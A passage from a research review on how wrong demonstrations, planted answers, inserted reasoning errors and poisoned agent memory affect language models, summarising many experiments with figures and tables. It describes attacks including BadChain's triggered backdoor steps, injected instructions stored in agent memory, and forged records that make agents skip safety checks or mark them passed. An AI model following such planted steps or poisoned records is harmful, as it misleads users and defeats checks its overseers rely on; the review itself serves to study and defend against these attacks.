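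The attacker has to know the query and the model's weights to choose the output exactly, but an accidental error can still change it a lot. If someone types 20 instead of 2 in one of the four examples, the prediction rises from 2 to 6.5.

### Labels with a limited range

The attack on labels works only if a label can be arbitrarily large. Suppose instead that every label is +1 or −1, every input is 1, and the model's answer is the sign of its prediction. If all M labels should be +1 and k of them are flipped, the prediction is

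ŷ = (M − 2k) / M

With one flipped label out of eight, the prediction falls from 1 to 0.75 and the answer stays the same. Four flipped labels give a tie, and a fifth reverses the answer. Flipping one label moves the prediction by at most 2/M, where M is the number of examples, so each label has less influence in a longer prompt. The inputs must also have a limited range, because an example with an input of 17 would count as much as 17 ordinary ones.

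In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same threshold in a more general setting with labels of ±1. Some of their examples contain an extra pattern that makes the label unreliable. A one-layer linear transformer generalises well only if fewer than half of the examples are corrupted this way. A one-layer version of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, can generalise well even when nearly all of them are corrupted, because its gate learns to filter them out. But it needs training on prompts with similar corruption, so it might not filter out a new kind of error.

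Language models can also withstand many flipped labels in tasks with two possible answers. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested 21 models with up to seven billion parameters and measured the largest share of labels they could flip before accuracy fell below 70%. In prompts with eight examples, the share was 44% for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 51% for the 1.5 billion model and 59% for the 3 billion model.

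We shouldn't take the two higher figures literally, because Zhang and colleagues describe flipping at most half of the labels in their tests. The measure also favours models that are accurate to begin with, because their accuracy has further to fall before it reaches 70%. Across all 21 models, accuracy with correct labels correlated strongly with tolerance (0.90). Still, a model that tolerates three wrong labels out of eight is much more robust than one that a single wrong operator can mislead.

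The operator task has only three possible rules, so a limited range of answers doesn't protect a model by itself. Addition would win a simple vote count seven to one. A model that averaged the results of the two rules, as a linear transformer averages labels, would answer 8.5 for 6 ? 2, which matches neither rule. The language models instead tended to apply the minority rule in full, which gives 12. The theorem therefore shows how fragile learning from examples can be, but it doesn't explain these errors.

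### Evidence from less simple models

Anwar and colleagues also tested transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained these models only on linear regression, never on text, with 40 examples per prompt. The researchers searched for a damaging change by adjusting the chosen examples step by step until the output came close to their target.

Changing the input of one example was often enough to get very close to the answer the attacker wanted. Changing labels was less effective, and the attacker usually had to alter several of them. The formula from the theorem made these models' predictions worse but did not produce the attacker's intended answer.

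An attack designed for one small model usually worked on another that differed only in its random starting weights, but attacks often failed to transfer between larger models. The number of flawed examples that is enough to mislead one model may therefore not be enough for another with the same architecture.

Language models differ even more from the model in the theorem. They use softmax attention and many layers, and they choose among words instead of adding up numbers. They also have prior knowledge of most tasks, whereas the linear model in the derivation starts from w = 0. The theorem gives no estimate of how many bad examples a language model can tolerate, but it shows that learning well from clean examples does not by itself make a model resistant to outliers.

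### Whether deeper or larger models need more bad examples

A different theory starts with a model that has already learned something about the task. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each layer of a linear transformer as one step of gradient descent away from what the model learned in training. They repeat a misleading example N times. The example is correctly labeled and resembles the query, but it lies just across the boundary between the two classes, so it has the opposite label.

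A well-trained deep model takes many small steps instead of a few large ones. With L layers, n examples per prompt in training and inputs of d dimensions, Li and colleagues prove that

error ≤ c₁ − c₂ · (1 − a/L)ᴸ

where a grows roughly in proportion to N · d / n, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The power term describes how much of the model's initial tendency survives the misleading examples. If a is 0.9, it equals 0.10 with one layer, 0.30 with two and 0.38 with eight. It can never exceed 0.41, however many layers the model has. More layers therefore help, but most of the benefit comes from the first few, and repeating the example more often works against it.

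They saw the same trend in GPT-2 models. The models answered tennis when asked for Rafael Nadal's best sport. The researchers then put a true sentence before the question, saying that Nadal is not good at basketball, and repeated it until the answer changed to basketball. This took 2 repetitions in the model with 12 layers, 8 in the one with 24 and 11 in the one with 36. The deeper models also had more parameters, so depth may not be the cause. And since the sentence was true, the test doesn't show how the models would respond to false examples.

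Other work disagrees about the effects of depth and size. Anwar and colleagues found that robustness did not consistently improve between 2 and 16 layers, perhaps because they searched for the most damaging change for each model instead of repeating a fixed example. Zhang and colleagues proved that the change of task a one-layer linear model can safely withstand grows at least as fast as the square root of its attention head size. But their proof covers changes of task, not wrong examples in a prompt. In their tests of language models, a Cerebras model with 24 layers tolerated fewer flipped labels than a related one with 12.

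Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, reached the opposite conclusion about size. In their analysis of linear models, a small model can use only the features of the input that vary most. A larger one also uses minor features, so it picks up more of the noise from bad examples. Their tests with Llama models on five language tasks agreed with this, as did Gao and Gao's finding that swapped labels had more influence on larger Qwen3 models.

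These theories don't strictly contradict one another, because they involve different definitions of size and different kinds of bad examples. A large model may be less affected by a weak misleading pattern but follow a clear false rule more closely. None of these theories justifies concluding that larger models are safer in general.

### Why no single number answers the question

How many flawed examples are enough depends partly on what they are meant to do. One may be enough to change some answers while barely changing average accuracy. Controlling the exact output is harder, and took several altered labels even in the small transformers that Anwar and colleagues studied.

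The share of wrong examples in a prompt matters as well as their number. Anwar and colleagues found that a fixed number of altered examples could be less harmful in a longer prompt, but that length made little difference if the altered share stayed the same. The number of bad examples therefore means little without the total number of examples. A low share isn't necessarily safe either, since one wrong operator in eight is only 12.5%.

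Models need the examples more for some tasks than for others. The smallest Qwen2.5 model that Zhang and colleagues tested lost accuracy 18 times as fast on a task with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" as on film reviews, which it could largely judge from prior knowledge.

An average threshold is misleading for anyone worried about sabotage, because an error's effect depends on its position in the prompt. An accidental error can occur anywhere, so the average loss over all positions is a fair estimate of its effect. An attacker may be able to put an error where it does the most harm. The 16-point average loss in Jiao and colleagues' tests is therefore a better guide to accidents than to attacks, which could cause losses closer to the 58-point maximum.

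Even for an ideal reasoner, errors that share a rule are stronger evidence for a wrong rule than unrelated errors are. Suppose five of eight examples fit addition and the three wrong ones fit multiplication. With a 10% error rate, the odds in favour of addition are 9², or 81 to 1. If the three wrong examples instead fit neither rule, they don't support multiplication, and the odds are at least 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. With the same number of wrong examples, the odds in favour of addition are more than 700 times as high when the errors don't fit multiplication.

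## Reasoning models given wrong examples or wrong partial solutions

If seven examples fit addition and one fits multiplication, a careful person would count them, set the odd one aside and add. Reasoning models can write out this kind of comparison before they answer, and they often learn in training to recheck their own steps. Whether this helps them reject an error depends partly on where the error is.

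A model can ignore a flawed demonstration and work out the query from what it knows, because the demonstration is about a different problem. A user's wrong suggestion or a mistake in a partial solution is harder to ignore because it is already an answer to the query, or part of one. But it is also easier to check, since the model is already working on that problem. We therefore can't assume that a model that resists errors in demonstrations will also resist errors about the query, or vice versa.

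### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Even correct examples can make reasoning models worse. *From Harm to Help* tested five open models from 2025. Three were Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the other two, with 7 and 32 billion, were trained on reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. For each question, software retrieved the most closely related problems from a collection of 114,000 as examples, with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

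Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. One example lowered it by roughly 6 to 16% on AIME and 1 to 5% on GPQA. Three examples lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and 4 to 8% on GPQA. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also lost accuracy, although the examples were in exactly the style they were trained on.

One of two causes the researchers propose is that the model treats two similar questions as the same and copies steps that don't belong. In their illustration, both questions use the digits 1 to 8. The example splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The query is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit once and are divisible by 22. The model concludes that the digits in odd positions add up to 18, as do those in even positions.

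The step is correct, although the researchers present it as a bad copy. A number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums of its alternate digits differ by a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference must be even, either 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require four different digits to add up to 7, but their smallest possible total is 10. Both sums must therefore be 18. The model may have reached this step for the wrong reason, but the case is poor evidence of harmful copying.

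The other proposed cause is that the model fails to adapt a useful method. In this illustration, the example lists every pair of neighbours that its rule forbids. The query has a row of 16 chairs, and nobody may sit between two other people. The model should have listed the forbidden groups of three, but it assumed that no two people could sit side by side. This is wrong because two people can take chairs 1 and 2 as long as chair 3 stays empty.

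In a further test, two of the smaller models reasoned with an example in view, then answered from only the question and their own reasoning. They did better than when the example stayed in view throughout, but still worse than with no example. So the example does some harm while the model writes its final answer, and more while it reasons.

The examples did contain useful information. Accuracy rose above the level with no examples when models first compared the example question with the query and extracted the method, then solved the query without seeing the example's solution. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from 2025, went from 34% to 48% on AIME. The older reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points.

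### Why more examples sometimes help

In other experiments, more examples helped reasoning models. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, put up to 128 worked solutions into prompts for Qwen3 models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The models' accuracy in mathematics generally rose with the number of examples. On geometry problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 66.2% with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples. Models without reasoning training, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, often got worse as the number of examples grew.

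How the researchers chose examples probably explains part of the disagreement. In their main tests, Chung and colleagues did not match the examples to the query. When they picked the solved problems most similar to each query, models did worse on all three reasoning tasks than with other selections. *From Harm to Help* also retrieved closely related problems. Two questions can look alike but need different methods, so similarity may lead a model to copy the example's method when it doesn't apply. The comparison of 16 examples with 128 also does not show whether either number is better than none.

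Prompt length may also matter. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when retrieved examples replaced random ones, and attributes the drop to longer prompts and distraction from the query. These figures come only from settings where prompts with examples had already done worse than prompts without them, so they don't represent a typical loss.

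None of these tests used false examples. In school mathematics, the content of examples has had little effect on strong non-reasoning models, but these results show that it sometimes affects reasoning models. A model that copies unsuitable steps from a correct solution could presumably copy false steps too.

### False examples and models from 2026

FakeContext-Bench is the closest thing to a direct test of false examples on models released in 2026. Its invented scientific theories often misled GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the researchers separated the effect of the examples from that of the user's claim to have checked the theory only in Qwen3 base models. No published test seems to isolate the effect of false worked examples on a current reasoning model.

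*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) provides some indirect evidence by studying wrong task descriptions. Its prompts contain numerical examples that follow a hidden rule, a description of that rule, and a statement of how precise and reliable the description is. The study compares the models' predictions with those of an ideal reasoner.

In their theory, even a small doubt about whether a description fits the task can greatly reduce its value. For a rule with five unknown numbers, a very precise description is worth about 106 correct examples if it is certain to fit the task. If there is a 10% chance that it belongs to another task, it is worth fewer than five, because nothing else in the prompt can confirm it. Once the prompt also contains 100 examples, the same doubtful description is worth about 84 additional examples.

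Without reasoning, every language model that Nguyen and colleagues tested underused very precise descriptions. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal. In a version where one description in ten was about the wrong task, the three models tested with reasoning also relied less on a description that the examples contradicted. Reasoning can thus help a model discard bad information in its prompt. But these models had a warning about the risk and correct examples that contradicted the description, while a prompt with false examples usually includes neither a warning nor correct evidence.

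When Yang and colleagues gave models demonstrations with false reasoning or answers, the probabilities that the models assigned to their own output became unstable. The researchers suggest that the models had detected the errors, but large numbers of such demonstrations still lowered their accuracy.

### Wrong answers to the query itself

The effect of seeing a wrong answer to the same question is much better documented. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied two situations. In the first, a user asks for a solution and suggests a wrong answer. In the second, the conversation already contains wrong answers that appear to come from the model, and the user repeats the question without pointing out the mistakes.

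The ten models tested include three large ones, GPT-4.1 (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). The other seven are older or smaller open models with two to nine billion parameters. Wrong answers in the prompt lowered the three large models' performance by an average of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding.

Each of these figures combines both situations. In mathematics, the average loss was 39% after a user's suggestion and 37% after the model's supposed earlier mistakes. In coding, the losses were 45% and 36%. The main text does not specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original score. With a 38% loss, a model that starts at 80% would fall to 42% if the loss is in points, but only to about 50% if it is a share.

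The mathematics test had only 43 problems, all about the positions and intersections of shapes. These were the problems with numerical answers from a set of 50. The planted answer was normally the model's most common wrong answer, so the model already had some tendency to give it. If a model always solved a problem, the researchers planted a random whole number between 0 and 100.

The selection of coding problems was more unusual. For each model, Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems that it had failed at its first attempt, from a set of 511. The loss therefore measures how much a wrong solution in the prompt lowers a model's chance of success on another try. This is a realistic situation for someone who can't get a bug fixed, but the loss doesn't show how much a wrong suggestion would hurt on problems that the model normally solves. Each model had its own set of problems, so we can't compare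 scores between models.

The evidence that repeating a wrong answer does more harm comes mainly from three small models, with two to four billion parameters, on six multiple-choice tests. Their performance fell by 10 to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24 to 62% after the same answer appeared five times. Nam and colleagues mention similar trends in the large models.

Many of the new errors were copies of the planted wrong answer. On GPQA, after ten repetitions, 75 to 99% of the wrong answers from each of the seven small models matched the planted one. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time. Models can copy correct answers just as readily. When five coding problems came with a correct solution that appeared to be Sonnet 4.6's own earlier answer, the model wrote the same program in all 50 attempts on three of them.

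These experiments provide less evidence about long reasoning than a reader might expect from the list of models. GPT-4.1 and the seven small models don't produce long reasoning before they answer, and the researchers limited Gemini's reasoning to 2,048 tokens. A model allowed to reason for longer might have rejected more of the wrong answers.

### Misleading text inside the reasoning

Misleading text can also appear in the middle of a model's own reasoning. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took questions that a model answers correctly, cut off its reasoning at the start or partway through, inserted a passage of its reasoning about a different question, and had it continue. They measured recoverability, the share of questions that the model still got right.

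The tests covered 15 open models from 2025 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics questions that all 15 models normally solve every time, recoverability averaged 74.9% but varied greatly between models.

| Model | Average score on mathematics tests (%) | Recoverability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 |
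| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 |

AM-Thinking-32B had the best test score of all 15 models and the second-worst recoverability, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered almost every time.

The inserted passage was sensible reasoning about something else, so the test measures whether a model can return to its question, not whether it can detect a false step. Insertions did the most harm at the very beginning, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the model's first paragraph in place, recoverability rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which stayed below 60%.

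A model with high recoverability may still have poor judgement. Li and Goyal also gave ten models the beginning of a stronger model's correct solution to mathematics problems that the ten could rarely or never solve. On the problems that were hard for all ten, no model got more than 9.2% right, even though some of the openings already contained the answer. Qwen3-1.7B got only 6.1%. Part of its robustness may be a tendency to ignore inserted text, whether helpful or not.

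Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false steps, such as 3 + 4 = 6. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On school word problems, the distilled models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55 to 78% of cases, however, their reasoning ended in a wrong result but their final answer was right. In one case, the reasoning reached $20, but the model gave the correct answer of $18. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the error much more often, in 42.7% of the word problems and 81.9% of a set of harder competition problems.

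The effect persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not just ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again. Reading only the written reasoning can therefore mislead readers about whether a planted error changed the answer.

Models rarely repaired their own mistakes. The results of Phan and colleagues imply that when unaltered reasoning ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right in at most about 11% of cases. This doesn't necessarily mean that planted errors are easier to detect, because they often occur in problems that the model can solve, whereas its own mistakes are concentrated in problems that it finds hard.

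*Re²* (2026) describes an experiment in which models continued from the first part of a wrong response. When given only the first 20% of the response, the models were usually already much less accurate than when they started the same problem from scratch, and longer openings lowered accuracy further.

Long reasoning often contains several attempts at the same question. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined these attempts in Qwen3 models and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. When the first solution was wrong, later ones corrected it in only about 1 to 8% of cases. For every model on both tests, later attempts changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than they corrected a wrong one.

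Jiang and colleagues also added remarks to the reasoning of Qwen3-8B to signal that it contained an error. These warnings helped far more during the first solution, when the model made a real correction in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, it usually reworded the same faulty logic or refused to change anything.

There is similar evidence from other tasks. In the interactive visual puzzles of *TuringSpace* (2026), models that failed had typically misread the screen in their first steps. More than four fifths of their reasoning built on the mistake, and they sometimes invented evidence for it. *CCTU* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning improved most models' results in a test of tool use but didn't help Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. During longer reasoning, some models became more confident in a wrong first solution and failed to adjust to feedback.

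### Which errors do the most damage

Some errors in a partial solution lower a model's accuracy much more than others. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models, ranging from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, finish partly written solutions to GSM8K problems. They tested five kinds of change to the partial solutions, using 100 problems for each, and compared the models' accuracy when continuing from the changed text and from the correct version.

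| Change to the partial solution | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) | Change in robustness with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15 | 18.0 | 58 | +0.194 |
| Different units, such as seconds for minutes | 8.6 | 33 | +0.065 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 | +0.026 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | +0.031 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 0.4 | 6 | +0.006 |

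Robustness here means accuracy with the changed text divided by accuracy with the correct text, so 1 means no loss. False calculations reduced accuracy the most, and model size mattered most for this type of error. The accuracy of Gemma 3 with four billion parameters fell from 95% to 39%, while that of GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy.

Models can treat the same kind of error differently. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, accepted 42 + 14 = 54 and calculated the rest from 54. In another, Gemini 3 Flash called the false result a typo and recalculated it. Mistral Large said it would review the partial solution and reached the right answer, but never identified the error.

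The losses from changed units are hard to interpret because the calculations remain valid and many of the questions don't specify a unit. The false equations attributed to an author were often absurd, such as one in which three quarters of 4,000 is −8,528. That may be why they did much less harm than the wrong suggestions in the pigeonholing experiments, which were often mistakes the model tended to make on its own.

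The table also makes the effect of size look more precise than it is, because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the size of the closed models. They put GPT-5.2 at two trillion parameters, yet it lost slightly more to false calculations than Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. With 100 problems, a difference of two points could easily be chance. The gap between small and large models is much clearer. The five models with an actual or estimated size of at most eight billion parameters lost 25 to 58 points, while none of the other eight models lost more than eight points.

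### Whether stronger models are safer

*Fragile Thoughts* provides good evidence that larger models are less easily misled by simple mistakes. They can solve school word problems without help, so they can notice that 9 × 4 is not 15. This advantage should shrink on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where it can't easily tell which step is wrong. GSM8K is too easy for the larger models to test this.

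Li and Goyal's results show that some strong models are easy to distract, but they don't establish that greater strength makes a model easier to distract. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) cites the results as a case of inverse scaling, in which stronger models do worse. But across Li and Goyal's 15 models, the correlation between mathematics scores and recoverability is only about −0.2, and it disappears without AM-Thinking-32B. In coding, the correlation is about −0.4 across 14 models, which is still weak evidence.

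Being able to solve a question also gives a model only limited protection against wrong answers in the prompt. Nam and colleagues tested small open models on GPQA and found only a weak correlation between how often a model solved a question normally and how often it solved it after seeing wrong answers. The correlation generally weakened as the wrong answer appeared more often.

Training may explain more of the differences between models than size does. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions written by three reasoning models. The ones trained on solutions from AM-Thinking-32B reached similar test scores to the others but recovered less well from distractions, as did AM-Thinking-32B itself. Since every training solution was correct, the weakness must have come from that model's style of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved their recoverability by 15 to 29% and their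 test scores by only 5 to 8%.

Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning helps because a model makes mistakes during training and earns a reward when it recovers from them. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues point out that the usual method rewards right answers only when the prompt is free of errors, so the model never has to decide whether to distrust text that someone else has supplied. Both observations can be true, since a model could learn to correct its own mistakes and still accept a false step from another source.

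## How flawed examples get into deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the flawed example into the prompt themselves. In a working product, software usually assembles the prompt from several sources. Anyone who controls one of those sources can add a flawed example to the prompt, deliberately or by mistake.

### Who can put an example in a prompt

The most obvious source is the developer. Someone who builds a homework checker might type three solved sums into a template that the program adds to every request. A mistake in one of those sums affects every user until somebody notices it. Schaeffer and colleagues found such mistakes even in published research, in the prompts for three of their 23 tasks.

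Developers can also get a ready-made prompt from someone else. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points to freelancers who sell prompt writing online, any of whom could be malicious. An attacker could also compromise a chatbot or an input tool and change the prompt on its way to the model.

A third source is a shared collection of solved problems. For each query, software looks up the most similar problems and pastes them into the prompt. Many of these examples come from crowd workers, public websites and other models, which all make mistakes. Outsiders may also be able to add entries. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) considers agents that practise on tasks from public sources or user submissions, where an attacker can supply both a task and its reference answer.

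The last source of flawed examples is an agent's own memory. An agent is a language model in a program that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. Many agents save a record of each finished task and later retrieve it as an example for a similar task.

### A prompt from a third party

BadChain is the best-known study of third-party prompts. Some of its worked examples have the triggered flaw described earlier, in which the question contains an odd phrase or string of characters and the rationale contains an extra false step. In the arithmetic tasks, this step multiplies the correct result by a fixed number.

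Xiang and colleagues tested four models on six sets of reasoning questions. When the query contained the trigger, the attack's average success rate was 97.0% for GPT-4, 87.1% for PaLM 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5 and 76.6% for Llama 2. Without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed in most cases, so a buyer's ordinary tests would probably miss the flaw.

These rates measure whether the model took up the planted step. GPT-4 less often gave the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted, because that also required getting the rest of the problem right. In one version of the attack on competition mathematics, the rates were 82.4% for taking up the step and 47.1% for giving the attacker's answer. When the researchers changed only the answers, without adding a step, the success rate never exceeded 18.3%. This fits the earlier point that a bare wrong answer gives a model little to copy.

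The attack was also sensitive to the trigger's position. On GSM8K, moving the trigger from the end of the query to the middle cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 97% to 6%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable, but they compared only four models, all from 2023 or earlier.

### Why agent memory matters most now

A developer can proofread the eight examples in a fixed prompt, but an agent's memory grows by itself and often nobody reads it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents with this kind of memory. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and used them as demonstrations.

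The researchers compared four rules for what to save. All the agents started with 100 to 180 records and mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed correctly.

| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
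| Tasks with results that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new, even though no attacker was involved. Letting a language model decide what to save helped the health-records agent a lot, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original memory. Only the strictest rule for what to save helped all three agents, but it used known answers, which a deployed agent doesn't usually have.

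Xiong and colleagues also found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. A bad record therefore has the most influence on the tasks that are most likely to retrieve it. If the agent saves its mistake, later tasks can retrieve that too. When the researchers replaced the driving agent's saved outputs with correct ones, performance improved immediately. Under the two looser saving rules that added new records, the gap between the real and the corrected memory widened over time.

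*Hippo* (2026) describes how a single record in an agent's memory caused 24 failures. The agent had to list the software projects with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. The correct answer was "N/A" because there were none. The program that wrote lessons for the agent's memory had access to this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. This advice was correct, but it didn't explain how to search for the projects. The agent retrieved the lesson in three related tasks and answered "N/A", although suitable projects existed. It failed each task in all eight attempts.

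*StateWise* (2026) changed one record in an agent's memory and left everything else the same. Across 150 cases, the agent completed 80.7% of tasks with the correct record, 45.3% with the record removed, and slightly fewer with the record corrupted. Most of the loss from corruption therefore came from lacking the correct information. Similarly, when GPT-3.5 did base-9 addition, false steps in the examples mainly cancelled the examples' benefit.

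Some agents save general lessons instead of whole tasks, which makes errors harder to remove. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle in which a faulty lesson shapes the agent's next attempt, from which the agent draws a new lesson. The error can therefore outlast the record that introduced it. Agents can also invent lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a run of 200 tasks in which GPT-5.4 saw both its successes and its failures. The researchers expected this to help it discard bad strategies, but two of its five final strategies were versions of the same fictional rule.

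### Stored, retrieved and followed

A bad record in memory does harm only if the system stores it, later retrieves it, and the model follows it. The chance of harm is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(followed, if retrieved)

If each of these probabilities is 80%, harm results in about 51% of cases. A fixed prompt always gives the model every example, so only the last factor matters. BadChain measured only that factor.

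Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured all three in assistants that remember things about their users. The attacker puts text in a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The text is intended to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The researchers then checked whether the memory came up in a new conversation and affected what the assistant did.

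The tests covered memories meant to influence conversation and memories meant to influence actions, such as how the assistant handles files. The percentages in the table are for later queries on a related topic.

| Model | Conversation: stored | Retrieved | Followed | Actions: stored | Retrieved | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
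| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |

Retrieval rates were similar because a separate program chose which memories to show each model. The models differed most in how often they stored false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored a false memory about actions, but when one was in the prompt, it followed it 60% of the time. Multiplying the three rates for actions gives about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.4, the lowest and highest results. Pulipaka and colleagues' own estimates for the whole chain ranged lower, from 3% to 66%.

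The rates depend on the set-up as well as the model. When a separate program wrote the memories, GPT-5.5's storage rate for actions fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. On unrelated topics, the system retrieved the false memory in 3 to 18% of cases, and the models followed it in at most 17% of the cases where they saw it.

### Records that carry an instruction

The false memories in that study were facts and preferences, not solved problems. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) also measured all three conditions, but for instructions. An agent worked through a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and an early tool result contained an attacker's instruction. The researchers tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. "Retrieved" is the percentage of later tasks in which the memory system returned the instruction.

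| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Followed when retrieved | Followed when retrieved, after tuning the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 47.1 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 64.1 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 29.3 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 32.1 |

Graphiti stored almost every instruction but retrieved relatively few, because its search returns short facts instead of the full text of an earlier session. The number of instructions a system stores is therefore a poor measure of risk by itself.

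Filling the memory with harmless material also reduced the danger. When tasks came from several areas and the memory held about 50 earlier conversations, agents carried out the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But each run included many tasks, so the agent using Memora still carried out the instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

A record that teaches a wrong method, such as 86 + 57 = 143 in base 9 marked as a success, contains no command and does harm only when the agent applies the method to a new task. In one case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), the agent's memory associated the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a new problem, the agent recognised that the correct answer was 61 but doubled it and answered 122.

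Some records in an agent's memory are phrased as facts but work like instructions. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) discusses forged notes recording a safety check as complete, which lead the agent to skip it. Ordinary conversations can have a similar effect. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a student who had failed an exam asked for kindness. The agent saved this as a general rule about empathy and later approved an incorrect solution.

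### False records of success

Studies of stored records that describe a wrong method cover only parts of the chain from storage to harm. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) measured retrieval in a data-analysis agent that ran on GPT-4o and executed code it found in documentation. An attacker's document made the agent build a memory of 110 records, of which 100 described sound methods and 10 recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed. Labels on the 10 unsafe records presented them as proven successes.

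Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were false, although false records made up only 9% of the memory. The agent searched both for shared words and for similar meaning, so a false record only had to match in one of these ways. But the researchers wrote both the false records and the test requests, so the percentage could be lower for real requests.

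The study did not test whether an agent would choose to store such records, because the attacker's code wrote them directly. It also states that the agent adopts the shortcuts but does not give a rate. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap by adapting the attack to GSM8K. The attack had a success rate of 52.6% there, but GSM8K consists of school arithmetic rather than the original data-analysis tasks.

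### True records that lead to a wrong rule

Wang, Lou and colleagues also designed an attack that needs no false solutions. It uses unusual problems that are solved correctly, but with methods that fail on ordinary problems. Each solution comes with a warning that something terrible could happen if the agent used a different method. When the agent summarises its experience, it tends to turn the unusual method into a general rule.

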